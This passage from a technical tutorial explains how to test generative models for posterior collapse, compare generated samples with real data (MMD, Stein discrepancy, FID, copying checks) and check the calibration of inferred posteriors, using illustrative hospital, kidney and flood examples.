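Autoregressive decoders need a separate check at each step, because they can use z at the start of a sequence and then stop using it. Li, Cheng and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Study of Posterior Stability for Time-Series Latent Diffusion*, examined models trained on the first 12 hours of hospital patients' records. They compared the decoder's internal state for the actual inputs with its state when all inputs are zero, and used gradients along the straight line between the two sets of inputs to divide the difference among z and the earlier readings. The shares add up to 1, though individual shares can be negative. Averaged over 500 series, the share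 of z fell almost exponentially towards zero as the series went on. When they shuffled the readings in time, so that the previous reading did not help predict the next, the previous reading still had a share of about 0.1 to 0.2. A swap test that reports only the total for the 12 hours could miss the decline in z's influence, because a large effect in the first hour or two could keep the total high.

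Even a decoder that uses z may not use it for the property a practitioner needs. Barkhof and Aziz infer z from a real example, decode it, and use a simple statistical model to check whether the result shares a chosen property with the original. With handwritten digits, models with a low KL term did not preserve which digit it was. With English sentences, only models with a high KL term preserved length, and only to some extent, but a higher KL term made the match in topic worse. A hospital could run the same check for diagnosis or kidney function.

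### What collapsed dimensions can still reveal

The variance of a dimension's mean measures how much it varies. Clapham and colleagues also tested what that variation can predict. They rescaled every dimension to the same variance, then trained logistic classifiers to predict the class label from the encoder means. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions with the active dimensions alone, with the collapsed dimensions added, and with random noise added instead.

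| Model and images | Active only | With collapsed | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable VAE, photographs of toys | 63.8 | 96.7 | 61.2 |
| Identifiable VAE, simple shapes | 43.1 | 80.1 | 42.0 |
| β-VAE, photographs of toys | 54.1 | 60.5 | 53.4 |
| β-VAE, simple shapes | 44.1 | 50.4 | 44.3 |

The identifiable VAE's encoder receives the label as an input, so traces of the label in its collapsed dimensions are less surprising. But those dimensions also improved predictions of properties unrelated to the label. For the simple shapes, they raised accuracy on the shape's size from 41.0% to 51.2%. A β-VAE that never saw the labels behaved similarly when it had far more latent dimensions than it needed. A classifier using only its 118 collapsed dimensions, without any rescaling, identified the shape 53.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The β-VAE result comes from a single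 trained model, and all the experiments used images.

This is consistent with the finding that removing inactive dimensions hardly affects the likelihood. The decoder receives a random draw of z, with noise of standard deviation about 1 in a collapsed dimension, while the average difference between classes is around 0.01. Suppose two equally common groups of patients have means exactly 0.01 apart, and the means don't vary within a group. Someone who sees the means can tell the groups apart perfectly, but will guess correctly only 50.2% of the time from one random draw. In the experiments, accuracy from the collapsed dimensions also fell to chance when the classifier received draws instead of means.

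An auditor therefore can't treat collapse as evidence of privacy. Suppose a hospital shares encoder means with outside researchers and argues that they don't reveal HIV status because the related dimensions have collapsed. Researchers routinely rescale each column before fitting a classifier, and this could make HIV status recoverable. Rescaling can also introduce bias if the hospital trains a triage model on the rescaled means, because the model may pick up sex or ethnicity from dimensions that the audit dismissed as empty.

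The auditor should train a classifier for each sensitive attribute on the rescaled means, using all the dimensions. If a classifier fails, a stronger one might still succeed. Deleting the collapsed dimensions before release is safer and barely lowers the likelihood, though the active dimensions may also reveal the attribute. Releasing random draws instead of means also helps, but only if the recipient can't request many draws for the same patient. In the two-group example, averaging about 108,000 draws would identify a patient's group 95% of the time.

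### Testing by subgroup

The dimension z₄ in the hospital's table passes both encoder tests because adults dominate the averages. Song and colleagues argue that a single global threshold is unsuitable because inputs differ in how much information they need from z. Such a threshold misses collapse among inputs that need a lot of information and is too strict for those that need little. They define collapse with a tolerance that varies by input, but deliberately don't specify its form, so an analyst can't apply the definition directly.

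Testing each subgroup separately is a practical substitute. For z₄, the average KL is 0.81 nats for adults and 0.00005 nats for children, and the variance is 0.82 for adults and 0.0001 for children. A hundred children are enough for this comparison because the standard error of a variance from 100 roughly normal values is about 14%, while the variances of active and collapsed dimensions usually differ by a factor of hundreds or more.

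The variance has to be taken around the group's own mean. Suppose a dimension's posterior mean is 1 for every child and 0 for every adult, and 5% of patients are children. Its overall variance is 0.0475, so it counts as active, but it doesn't distinguish one child from another. For the same reason, the swap test should replace a child's z with another child's.

Collapse may also affect a group that the analyst did not define in advance. A histogram of one dimension's KL across individual inputs can reveal this if it has one cluster near zero and another well above it. Clapham and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern but have not validated it as a test. If the pattern appears, the analyst can read the records in the cluster near zero to see what they have in common. A group's low KL is not necessarily a fault, since its records may vary less, but the dimension is not a sound basis for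 decisions about that group.

### Certificates against constant collapse

In May 2026, Zhang, Peng and Zhang proposed a test with a provable threshold in *A Testable Certificate for Constant Collapse in Teacher-Guided VAEs*. It targets the case where the code z is the same for every input. The test requires a "teacher", a fixed rule that assigns each input x probabilities T(x) over some categories, for instance by clustering. A small prediction head is trained to reproduce these probabilities from z alone, and its loss is the average KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to its own.

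If the code is constant, the head must make the same prediction α for every input. Its loss is then

I_T + KL(average of T || α),

where I_T is the mutual information between the input and the teacher's category. The best constant prediction is the teacher's average, and its loss is exactly I_T. A head with a lower loss than I_T therefore proves that the code depends on the input. The margin is I_T minus the loss, and the researchers subtract a further 0.1 nats for safety.

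Suppose a teacher gives half of a hospital's patients a 90% chance of having form A of an illness and the other half a 10% chance. The best constant prediction is 50%, with a loss of 0.368 nats. A head that reads the code z and predicts 80% for the first half and 20% for the second has a loss of 0.037 nats. The margin is 0.33 nats, or 0.23 after the safety deduction, so the code is not constant.

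Zhang and colleagues tested this on two collections of photographs. They trained some models with a term that rewards the head for matching the teacher and others without it, then added the term to the second group. The margins below include the safety deduction.

| Training | CIFAR-100, two runs | Tiny-ImageNet, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| With the matching term | 0.55 and 0.61 | 5.02 |
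| Without it | −4.07 and −4.10 | −0.02 |
| Term restored | 0.54 and 0.57 | 5.03 |

A third CIFAR-100 run, with a less informative teacher, showed the same pattern with smaller but still positive margins. On Tiny-ImageNet, the models trained without the matching term had the best reconstructions. Good reconstructions therefore did not indicate an informative code.

The negative margins are weaker evidence than they look. Without the matching term, nothing trained the head to agree with the teacher. Its loss on CIFAR-100 was 4.605 nats (ln 100), about what it would be if the head gave all 100 categories equal probability. An ordinary VAE had a margin of −4.10 even though all 64 latent dimensions were active. *RST* (Zhang, Peng and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up paper by the same researchers, states that a margin of zero or less is inconclusive.

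*RST* proves that the margin, before any safety deduction, is a lower bound on how many nats of information the code carries about the teacher's category, so a positive margin shows that the code carries some. The bound holds exactly for the dataset used to compute it, but it gives no confidence level for new inputs. On five image collections, models trained to suit a prediction head fixed in advance had average margins between 1.32 and 1.97 nats, while ordinary VAEs averaged between −2.28 and −0.28.

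The certificate does not rule out other forms of collapse. If the hospital's head gave every child a 50% chance of form A and children made up 5% of patients, the margin would fall only from 0.33 to 0.31. The certificate also does not prove that the decoder uses the code, or that the model's distribution is close to the real one.

In its main experiments, *RST* computes the margin from the encoder mean, but the decoder receives a random draw. The experiments with collapsed dimensions showed that means can differ by label even when the differences are so small that the noise in the draw hides them. A positive margin could therefore come from a code that is useless to the decoder. The theorem also covers random draws, so an auditor should compute the margin on those.

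### What to retest after a remedy

Many remedies for collapse work by raising the KL term, but the KL term can rise without the latent variables carrying more information. The "free bits" method, for example, stops rewarding the model for lowering the KL term below a set minimum. A dimension like z₃ could meet a minimum of 0.25 nats without carrying any information. Barkhof and Aziz warn that a rise in the KL term can come entirely from the marginal KL. In one comparison by Song and colleagues on handwritten characters, strengthening a constraint on the decoder raised the KL from 110 to 120 nats but cut the share of active dimensions from 97% to 45%.

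After any such remedy, the analyst should repeat the active-units and swap tests rather than rely on the KL. A larger marginal KL also means draws from the prior land where the encoder rarely maps real data, so the model's samples may have become worse and need to be checked again.

Reducing the weight of the KL term may also shrink the encoder's posteriors almost to single points, as Pelsmaeker and Aziz note. The tests for collapse would then give excellent results even though the posteriors over z were far too narrow. Calibration tests can catch that error, but a fully collapsed posterior passes them, so a model trained with a reduced KL weight needs both kinds of test.

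## Comparing a model's samples with real data

A model can pass the tests for posterior collapse and still generate unrealistic data, so the analyst should also compare generated records with held-out real ones. A two-sample test measures how different the two samples are and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. Analysts usually reject the model if the p-value is below 5%.

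### Training a classifier to separate the samples

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 held-out patient records and its model generates another 2,000. The analyst trains a classifier on half of each group to tell real records from generated ones, then tests it on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, every guess has a 50% chance of being right. The number of correct guesses out of 2,000 then has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 22, so 1,060 correct guesses would give a p-value of about 0.4%.

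This test needs only samples from the model. Its accuracy is also easy to interpret, because the best possible classifier is right with probability ½ + ½ · (total variation distance). An accuracy of 53% suggests a distance of at least 0.06. If that accuracy comes from 1,060 correct guesses out of 2,000, we can say with 95% confidence that the distance is at least 0.02. The records that the classifier labels most confidently often show what is wrong with the model. Sometimes the cause is trivial, such as when the real measurements are whole numbers and the generated ones have decimals.

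If the classifier does no better than chance, it may just be a poor classifier. Some harmful faults in the model also barely raise the classifier's accuracy. For the thin-tailed river model, which makes floods a hundred times too rare, even the best classifier would be right only 50.5% of the time, and telling that apart from chance takes tens of thousands of test records.

### Comparing average similarities

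Kernel tests need no training. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two records are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarities within and between the two samples:

MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 · average k(real, generated).

The true MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only if the two distributions are identical (Liu and Gandy, 2026, *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*). An estimate from finite samples varies by chance, so the analyst needs to know how large it would tend to be if the distributions were identical. One way to find out is to pool all the records, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recompute the MMD. If 12 of 999 random splits give a value at least as large as the original,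 the p-value is 13/1,000, or 1.3%.

This test also needs only samples. Its result depends on the width of the kernel, the distance at which similarity fades. Liu and Briol (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, note that narrow kernels are better at detecting local differences and wide ones at detecting global differences. A common default is the median distance between records. Trying several widths and reporting the smallest p-value would produce too many false rejections, so the analyst should fix the width in advance or choose it on separate data.

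### Testing with the gradient of the log density

Some models provide a density, which allows a test without any generated samples. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*, built one that needs only the gradient of the model's log density at each real record. It rests on Stein's identity. If x comes from a density p with gradient s(x) = d log p(x)/dx, then

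E[s(x) f(x) + f′(x)] = 0

for any smooth function f whose product with p vanishes far from the data. The reason is that the bracket multiplied by p(x) is the derivative of f(x)p(x), which integrates to zero.

For example, the wide river model is a bell curve with mean 4 and variance 1.156, so s(x) = −(x − 4)/1.156. With f(x) = x − 4, the bracket becomes 1 − (x − 4)²/1.156. Its average would be zero if the peaks came from this model, but the real peaks have a variance of only 0.74, so the average is 0.36, which exposes the misfit.

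The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) is the largest such average over a whole family of functions, which a kernel k defines. Nobody has to search the family, because the squared discrepancy equals the average over pairs of real records of

u(x, x′) = s(x)s(x′)k + s(x) ∂k/∂x′ + s(x′) ∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂x′.

The p-value comes from a bootstrap. The analyst draws n records with replacement from the n real ones, lets wᵢ be the number of times record i appears, and averages (wᵢ − 1)(wⱼ − 1)u(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. After a thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as large as the observed average of u(xᵢ, xⱼ). *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) applies this kind of test to a restricted Boltzmann machine, a model whose density has an unknown constant factor. The test does not need this constant, because differentiating the log density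 removes it.

A normalizing flow provides the exact gradient of log p(x). A VAE does not, because this gradient is an average over the true posterior, which is unavailable. Generative adversarial networks provide only samples, so the analyst has to use a two-sample test.

*Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R* (2026) tests two mixture models, one with 2 components and one with 10, against 4,400 held-out records. The tests rejected both, with p-values of 0.0001 for the smaller model and about 0.002 for the larger. A related test found that the mismatch was easiest to detect in the right tail for the smaller model and on the left for the larger. The modeller can start by examining the fit in those regions.

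### When the modes have the wrong weights

Stein tests are poor at detecting wrong weights on well-separated modes. Suppose the data form two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 6. The model puts half its probability on each, but 90% of the real records belong to the left one. Near the left mode, the model's log density is almost exactly log(weight) + log(bell curve). The weight adds only a constant, so it has almost no effect on the gradient that the test uses.

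At x = 1, the gradients of the 50/50 and 90/10 densities differ by about 0.00003. They differ by more than 0.1 only between roughly x = 2.3 and x = 4.0, where just 1% of the data lie. However, if similarities between the modes are negligible, the squared MMD is (0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.32 times the average similarity within a mode, which is large enough to detect with a few dozen records from each source.

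Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023), in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, measured how often the Stein test detects that a model gives its modes the wrong weights, using 1,000 records per test. The model had two equally weighted modes, but all the records came from the left one. Once the modes were six standard deviations apart, the test rejected the model in only about 5% of runs, which is its false-alarm rate. It did no better at that separation when the records came from both modes, whatever the weights. Two existing variants of the test failed in the same way.

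Their fix moves the real records between the model's modes before testing them, using random jumps and an acceptance rule that leaves the model's distribution unchanged. If the model is right, the moved records still follow its distribution. If one mode holds too many records, more jump out of it than into it. The jumps are deliberately a little too long or too short, so the excess arrivals land off-centre, where the gradient-based test can detect them. In the two-mode example, this raised the rejection rate to nearly 100% when the mode weights were clearly wrong.

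The repair was less reliable on the harder problem of checking samples of possible sensor locations in a network. One set of samples clearly missed some modes. The version of the test that tunes the jump length on separate data rejected this set in 8 of 10 runs, but the version that combines many jump lengths never rejected it. Both versions have to find the modes and the shape of the density around them, which Liu and colleagues say can be extremely hard in high dimensions. They also designed the jumps for modes with elliptical contours.

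In *Correcting Mode Proportion Bias in Generalized Bayesian Inference*, Afzali, Muthukumarana and Wang (2025) instead multiply the bracket in Stein's identity by a weight that depends on the density. They fitted models to the velocities of 82 galaxies after replacing 10% or 20% of the velocities with values from a distant cluster. The weighted version recovered both peaks, while the standard version produced only one.

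But the weighted discrepancy is a tool for fitting parameters and has no p-value. It would also need a correction before anyone could use it as a test. Afzali and colleagues state that the weighted average is still zero for a correct model, but integration by parts leaves an extra term whenever the weight varies. For a standard bell curve with f(x) = x and their suggested weight, the average is about 0.3 even if the model is perfect.

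### Why a pass is weak evidence

A test may pass a bad model because it has too little power, or chance of rejecting that model. Power often falls as the number of measurements per record grows. Suppose a model of 1,000 independent measurements gets one of them wrong by a fifth of a standard deviation. To detect the error 80% of the time, a test of that measurement alone needs about 400 records from each source. An MMD test on all 1,000 measurements, with the usual median width, needs about 5,800 because chance differences in the other 999 hide the error.

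Stein tests can miss other differences besides mode weights. *Minimax Optimal Goodness-of-Fit Testing with Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Balasubramanian, 2024) shows that the standard test gives little weight to differences that oscillate rapidly, and proposes a version that gives them more. *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (Kanagawa, Barp and colleagues, 2022) proves that standard discrepancies can shrink to zero while the mean or variance stays wrong, and identifies kernels that avoid this problem. The problem matters if a decision depends on an expected loss, since a tiny probability of an enormous loss can dominate it.

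### Why every model eventually fails

*An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (Badaracco, Benevedes et al., 2026) derives roughly how much test data a good test needs to reject a trained model, even if the model family contains the true distribution. Training on N records leaves a small error in each parameter, which adds on average 1/(2N) nats to KL(data || model), so the divergence for a model with P parameters is about P/(2N). The most powerful test gains that much evidence per test record, so it can begin to reject the model at around N/P test records. The derivation assumes that N is much larger than P, which is often untrue of neural networks.

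In one example, researchers fitted a bell curve to data drawn from a bell curve. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records, their test eventually rejected the fitted curve as the test set grew larger than the training set. A rejection may therefore mean only that the test set was large.

The SIGMA framework changes the null hypothesis, which is the claim that a test can reject. Its null hypothesis is that the data came from a model that differs from the fitted one by no more than the usual training error, rather than from exactly the fitted model, as in an ordinary test.

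SIGMA first fits a mixture of bell curves and calculates how precisely the training data determine its parameters. It then compares two explanations of the test data. The first lets the parameters shift, with a penalty that grows as the shift exceeds the training error. The second also allows up to 500 local bumps in the density. The test statistic measures how much the bumps improve the fit beyond shifting the parameters alone. To find out how large the statistic gets by chance, the researchers draw a new training set from the fitted model, refit the mixture, and compute the statistic on a new test set drawn from the original fit. They repeat this 100 times.

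They ran the test with training sets of 100,000 records. If a test works properly and the model is as good as its training data allow, the median p-value should be about 0.5.

| Data | Ordinary test stays near 0.5 up to | SIGMA stays near 0.5 up to |
|---|---|---|
| Two artificial measurements | 10,000 test records | 200,000 |
| Four features of simulated particle jets | under 10,000 | 20,000 |

The jet result holds for mixtures of at least 256 components. A mixture with 128 components was too simple for the data and did visibly worse. This is expected, because SIGMA allows for training error but not for a model family that cannot represent the true distribution.

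The method does not yet extend to large models. A mixture of 256 Gaussians has 3,839 parameters in four dimensions but 1.3 million in 100 dimensions. Badaracco and colleagues also tried ensembles of normalizing flows and found they captured only part of the training uncertainty. Refitting an ensemble for every simulated experiment would have taken too much computation to be practical.

SIGMA may also pass a model that is far too inaccurate for a decision maker to use. For example, a model trained on 50 records has large training errors, so the null hypothesis includes many bad models.

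### Dropped modes and copied records

A general test may miss a small group that the model never generates, so the analyst should count each group directly. Wu and colleagues' adversarial network would fail this check because only one of the 100 digits it generated was a 2. If each digit should appear about 10% of the time, the chance of getting at most one 2 is 0.03%, or at most 0.3% after correcting for testing all ten digits.

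If the data have no labels, the analyst can cluster the training records, assign held-out and generated records to the nearest cluster, and compare the counts with a chi-squared test. If a group makes up 2% of real patients, the analyst can reject the model at the 5% level when none of 150 generated records belongs to that group. However, the count is accurate only if the labels are. If a classifier wrongly assigns 2% of other patients to the group, the group will seem to be present even when the model generates none of its members.

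Copying is harder to detect with ordinary two-sample tests. Suppose a model stores 100,000 training records and returns one at random each time. Because every output is a real record, a sample of 300 will look exactly like real data, and it will usually contain no repeats.

To test for copying, the analyst splits the real records at random into two halves and trains the model on one. The analyst then finds the real record nearest to each generated record and notes which half it belongs to. If the model isn't copying, about 50% of these nearest records should come from the training half. The analyst can compute a p-value by keeping the generated records fixed, randomly reassigning the real records to two halves many times, and recounting each time.

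A few copies barely change this overall count. If 1% of 1,000 generated records are copies, the expected number of training neighbours rises only from 500 to 505, while chance alone moves the actual number by about 16. The analyst should therefore also look at the closest matches. If there are ten exact copies, the ten closest matches will all be training records, which would happen with a probability of only 1 in 1,024 without copying. The distance measure has to suit the data, since a copy of a photograph shifted by one pixel can look distant in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

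### Feature-based image scores

Developers of image models often report the Fréchet inception distance (FID) instead of a test. They pass real and generated images through a network trained to classify photographs and record its internal features. They then compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features for each set:

FID = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + trace(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½).

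A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) is better, but an FID of zero does not mean the distributions are the same. Suppose a feature is −1 for half of the real images and +1 for the rest, while the generated images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The means and variances match, so the FID for this feature is zero, though almost none of the generated values are −1 or +1. A model that copies its training images also gets an excellent FID.

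FID also depends on the number of images. For 100 independent features with variance 1, a perfect model has an expected FID of about 5 if the comparison uses 1,000 images from each source, and about 0.5 if it uses 10,000. Developers can therefore compare FIDs only if they used the same number of images, and no fixed value separates a good model from a bad one.

An MMD test on the same features would detect the two-cluster fault and give a p-value. Neither method can detect a fault that the features don't capture. For example, features from a network trained on everyday photographs might barely change when an X-ray shows a hairline fracture.

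### Choosing a tolerance in advance

Before seeing the result, the analyst should decide how much error is acceptable. Liu and Briol built a Stein test that rejects a model only if the discrepancy exceeds a chosen radius. For example, an analyst who expects up to 5% of the records to be corrupt can set the radius so that corruption alone rarely causes a rejection. But Liu and Briol acknowledge that the test then also tolerates any other fault of the same size.

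Passing that test still does not show that the model is close to the data. Liu and Gandy therefore use the null hypothesis that the discrepancy is at least as large as the tolerance, and the analyst accepts the model only if the data reject this. Their simpler version uses a normal approximation, but it can accept too many bad models when the tolerance is small, so they also developed a more conservative bootstrap version. Both versions can still miss differences that the chosen discrepancy does not detect. With a Stein discrepancy, for example, a model with a 50/50 split could still count as equivalent to data with a 90/10 split.

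They also propose choosing the tolerance from the data, as the smallest one at which the test has a given power. A tolerance chosen this way depends on what the test can achieve, and may be much larger than the decision allows.

It is safer to start from the decision. The town should build the higher barrier if the annual flood probability is above 500,000/200 million, or 0.25%. Under the thin-tailed model, this probability is 0.01%, so the test has to distinguish 0.01% from 0.25%. One simple test rejects the model if the record contains any flood. If the true probability is 0.25%, a 50-year record has only a 12% chance of containing a flood, so the town should take little reassurance from a pass. With 500 years of records, the chance would still be only 71%.

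For more complicated tests, the analyst can estimate the power by simulation. The analyst alters the model just enough to change the decision, draws test sets of the available size from the altered model, and counts how often the test rejects the original model.

The hospital's drug saves 10% of patients with form A of the illness and kills 6% of those with form B, so giving it to everyone does more good than harm only if more than 37.5% of patients have form A. Suppose the model generates the two forms equally often, but the true share of form A is 37.5%. A test that counts the forms among about 100 real patients will reject the model roughly 80% of the time. If the two forms are as far apart in the data as the modes in Liu and colleagues' experiment, a standard Stein test on 1,000 records would reject it only about 5% of the time.

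## Checking whether inferred uncertainties are right

Comparing generated records with real ones does not test a model's inferences about quantities that nobody can observe. Suppose a hospital uses one blood test to estimate how quickly a patient's kidneys clear a drug. A neural posterior estimator returns a distribution over clearance rates, but the hospital doesn't know the true rate to check it against. In a simulation the analyst sets the true rate, so most tests of inference use simulated patients.

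In a simple example, clearance has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The blood test result is the clearance plus an independent error, also with standard deviation 1. For a result x, the correct posterior is a bell curve with mean x/2 and standard deviation 0.71.

### Ranking the true value

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) repeats four steps:

1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior.
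2. Simulate data x from θ*.
3. Run the inference method on x and draw, say, 99 values from the posterior it returns.
4. Count how many of the 99 are below θ*. This count is the rank of θ*, from 0 to 99.

If the method returns the correct posterior, all 100 ranks should be about equally common after many repetitions. This is because drawing θ* from the prior and then simulating x gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing x first and then θ* from the correct posterior for that x. So for a given x, θ* and the method's 99 draws all come from the same distribution, and θ* is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks.

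With 1,000 repetitions and ten equal bins of ranks, each bin should hold about 100 ranks, give or take 19. If the hospital's posteriors are half as wide as they should be, the true value often falls below or above most of the draws, and the lowest and highest bins hold about 260 ranks each. Posteriors that are too wide concentrate the ranks in the middle bins, and posteriors centred too high shift them towards zero.

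Analysts usually rank each parameter separately, which can miss wrong correlations. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) tested a posterior that had the right distribution for each of two parameters but treated them as independent, when their true correlation was 0.8. The separate ranks looked fine, but ranking the parameters' sum, difference or product exposed the error fairly quickly.

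The same procedure works for a VAE. The analyst draws z from the prior, generates x with the decoder, and ranks z among draws from the encoder. This compares the encoder with the decoder's own posterior, so it can't show whether the decoder describes real data.

SBC takes hundreds or thousands of inferences. This is fast with an "amortized" estimator, a single network that handles any input in milliseconds, but much slower when each inference needs its own sampling run. In a psychology example by Deistler and colleagues, 200 runs took about seven hours.

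### Counting how often regions contain the truth

Expected coverage is easier to explain to someone who has to approve a model. For each simulated data set, the analyst takes the smallest region that holds 90% of the posterior probability and checks whether it contains the true value. Of 1,000 such regions, about 900 should contain it, give or take 19. If only 780 do, the method is overconfident, and its posteriors, if bell-shaped, are about 25% too narrow.

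The analyst can check whether the true value lies inside the 90% region without mapping the region. It does if fewer than 90% of the posterior draws have a higher density than the true value. This works even for the thrown ball, where the region is two separate ranges of angles. The analyst repeats the check at other levels, such as 50% and 95%.

If an amortized estimator fails the check, the analyst can use the same simulations to adjust its regions. In the example with 780 hits, the regions labelled 97% contain the truth about 90% of the time, so the hospital could report those as its 90% regions.

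This correction fixes only the average coverage. If a method's 90% regions contain the truth for 82% of one half of the patients and 98% of the other half, its overall coverage is still 90%. The analyst should therefore measure coverage separately for each group that matters. With 100 simulated children, the margin of error for that group's coverage is about 6 percentage points.

### Why a method that ignores the data passes

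A method that returns the prior whatever the data passes both SBC and the coverage test. In SBC, θ* and the 99 posterior draws are then 100 independent draws from the prior, so every rank is equally likely. In the coverage test, the 90% region is the same for every data set and contains 90% of the prior probability, so θ*, which is drawn from the prior, lands in it 90% of the time.

An encoder that has collapsed to the prior passes both tests perfectly. In the kidney example, it would give every patient the same 90% interval for clearance, −1.64 to 1.64, and about 90% of those intervals would contain the true value even though the encoder used no blood test results.

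Modrák and colleagues prove that the same problem arises when a method ignores only part of the data. If the method's posterior is correct given the part it uses, the method passes SBC for every test quantity that depends only on the parameters and that part.

### Test quantities that depend on the data

Their remedy is to rank a quantity that depends on both the data and the parameter, and they recommend the likelihood p(x|θ). The analyst computes it for θ* and for each posterior draw, then ranks θ* among the draws by likelihood, breaking ties at random.

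To see why this works, consider the ratio of the correct posterior density to the density the method returns. Modrák and colleagues prove that ranking by this ratio exposes any wrong posterior, given enough simulations. Normally nobody can compute the ratio, because it requires the correct posterior. But for a method that returns the prior, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ|x) / p(θ) = p(x|θ) / p(x),

and p(x) is the same for every θ. Ranking by likelihood is therefore the same as ranking by the ideal ratio, so it must expose the method.

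In the kidney example, the true clearance has a higher likelihood than about 70% of draws from the prior, on average. If the posterior were correct, that average would be 50%, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points over 20 simulations, so even a run this small would usually raise suspicion.

Modrák and colleagues found much the same in a model with three data points. By checking the likelihood, they detected a posterior equal to the prior within a handful of simulations, and needed about 20 simulations to detect one that ignored a single data point. When the posterior ignored one of 20 data points, checking the joint likelihood showed little even after 1,000 simulations, but checking the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the problem fairly quickly.

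Many simulators have no computable likelihood. For these, the analyst can use a simpler quantity, such as θ for patients with above-average readings and −θ for the rest. If the method returns the prior, the true clearance exceeds, on average, 67% of the draws when the reading is high and 33% when it is low. These errors cancel in ordinary SBC. Flipping the sign for low readings turns their 33% into 67%, so the overall average is 67% instead of 50%.

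It also helps to compute the information gain, the average of log q(θ*|x) − log p(θ*), where q is the posterior the method returns. The table compares three methods on the kidney example.

| Method | True values in the top or bottom tenth of ranks | Coverage of 90% regions | Draws less likely than the true value | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | 20% | 90% | 50% | 0.35 |
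| Half the correct width | 52% | 59% | 41% | −0.46 |
| Prior | 20% | 90% | 70% | 0 |

By this score, the overconfident posterior is worse than having no blood test. But a positive gain is not enough for approval, because the analyst usually doesn't know how much information a correct posterior would provide.

None of these quantities will show that a VAE's decoder ignores z, because the correct posterior is then the prior. Detecting this fault requires the tests for posterior collapse.

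### Random reference points

Computing a highest-density region requires a posterior density, which diffusion models can provide only with a lot of computation and some generators cannot provide at all. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test that needs only samples, Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP). For each simulated data set, the analyst picks a reference point among the possible parameter values and computes the share of posterior draws that lie closer to it than the true value does. If the posteriors are correct, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

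Lemos and colleagues prove that the posterior is exactly correct if the densities are continuous and the coverage is right at every level for every way of choosing the reference point from the data. In practice, a test tries only one or a few of these ways, so passing it gives a much weaker guarantee than the theorem does.

The choice of reference points matters most for a method that returns the prior. If the points don't depend on the data, the true value and the draws are again interchangeable, so the method passes. Lemos and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 simulations, each with 50 measurements. The prior had perfect coverage when they chose reference points at random, but failed when they placed each point at the first measurement plus a random offset. In the kidney example, using the reading as the reference point gives the same ranking as the likelihood, because the reading is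 more likely under clearances closer to it.

TARP also scales well to problems with many unknowns. Lemos and colleagues used it to check reconstructions of distant galaxies, in which 256 pixel values were unknown, and it distinguished an exact method from a slightly biased one.

A plot of TARP coverage against credibility level has to be read differently from one for highest-density regions, where any stretch below the diagonal is a sign of overconfidence. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) applies that rule to its TARP plot. When a posterior is too narrow, the true value tends to lie outside the cloud of draws, so it is either closer to the reference point than nearly all of them or farther away. If the kidney posteriors had half the correct width and the reference points were far away, the 10% regions would contain the truth 26%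 of the time and the 90% regions 74% of the time. Someone who looked only at the low levels would conclude that the posteriors were too wide. The supernova curve lies close to the diagonal throughout, so the misreading doesn't affect the paper's conclusion.

### Testing the posterior for one observation

All these tests average over many simulated data sets, but a doctor needs the posterior for one patient. The classifier test from the previous section would be suitable if anyone could draw samples from that patient's correct posterior. Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, found a way around this. They train a classifier on pairs of a parameter and a data set. Half the pairs come straight from the simulator, and in the other half a draw from the estimated posterior replaces the true parameter. The best possible classifier gives each pair a probability of

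p(θ|x) / (p(θ|x) + q(θ|x))

of being a simulator pair. If this is ½ for every θ at a particular x, the posterior for that x is correct.

The analyst uses the same classifier for every patient. To check one patient's estimated posterior, the analyst draws values from it, runs them through the classifier together with the patient's data, and averages the squared difference between each output and ½. To get a p-value, the analyst retrains the classifier many times with shuffled labels.

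For a method that returns the prior, the test also shows where the posterior is wrong. At a reading of 2, the best classifier gives a clearance of 1 a 70% probability of having come from the true posterior rather than the estimated one, and a clearance of −1 only 4%. The estimated posterior therefore has too little probability near 1 and far too much near −1.

Linhart and colleagues tried the local test on a four-parameter model of brain signals, with a posterior estimator trained on 50,000 simulations. Ranking each parameter separately showed no problem. Expected coverage showed that something was wrong, but not where. The local test showed that the errors grew as one parameter, the gain, moved away from zero, and were worst near the limits of its prior.

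If the local test uses a poor classifier, an inaccurate posterior will look accurate. On a harder benchmark with eight-dimensional data, the posteriors appeared to improve much faster with training when judged by the local test than when judged by a classifier with access to the correct posterior. Before relying on a pass, the analyst can deliberately make the posterior 25% too narrow and check whether the test detects the error.

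### How often neural methods are overconfident

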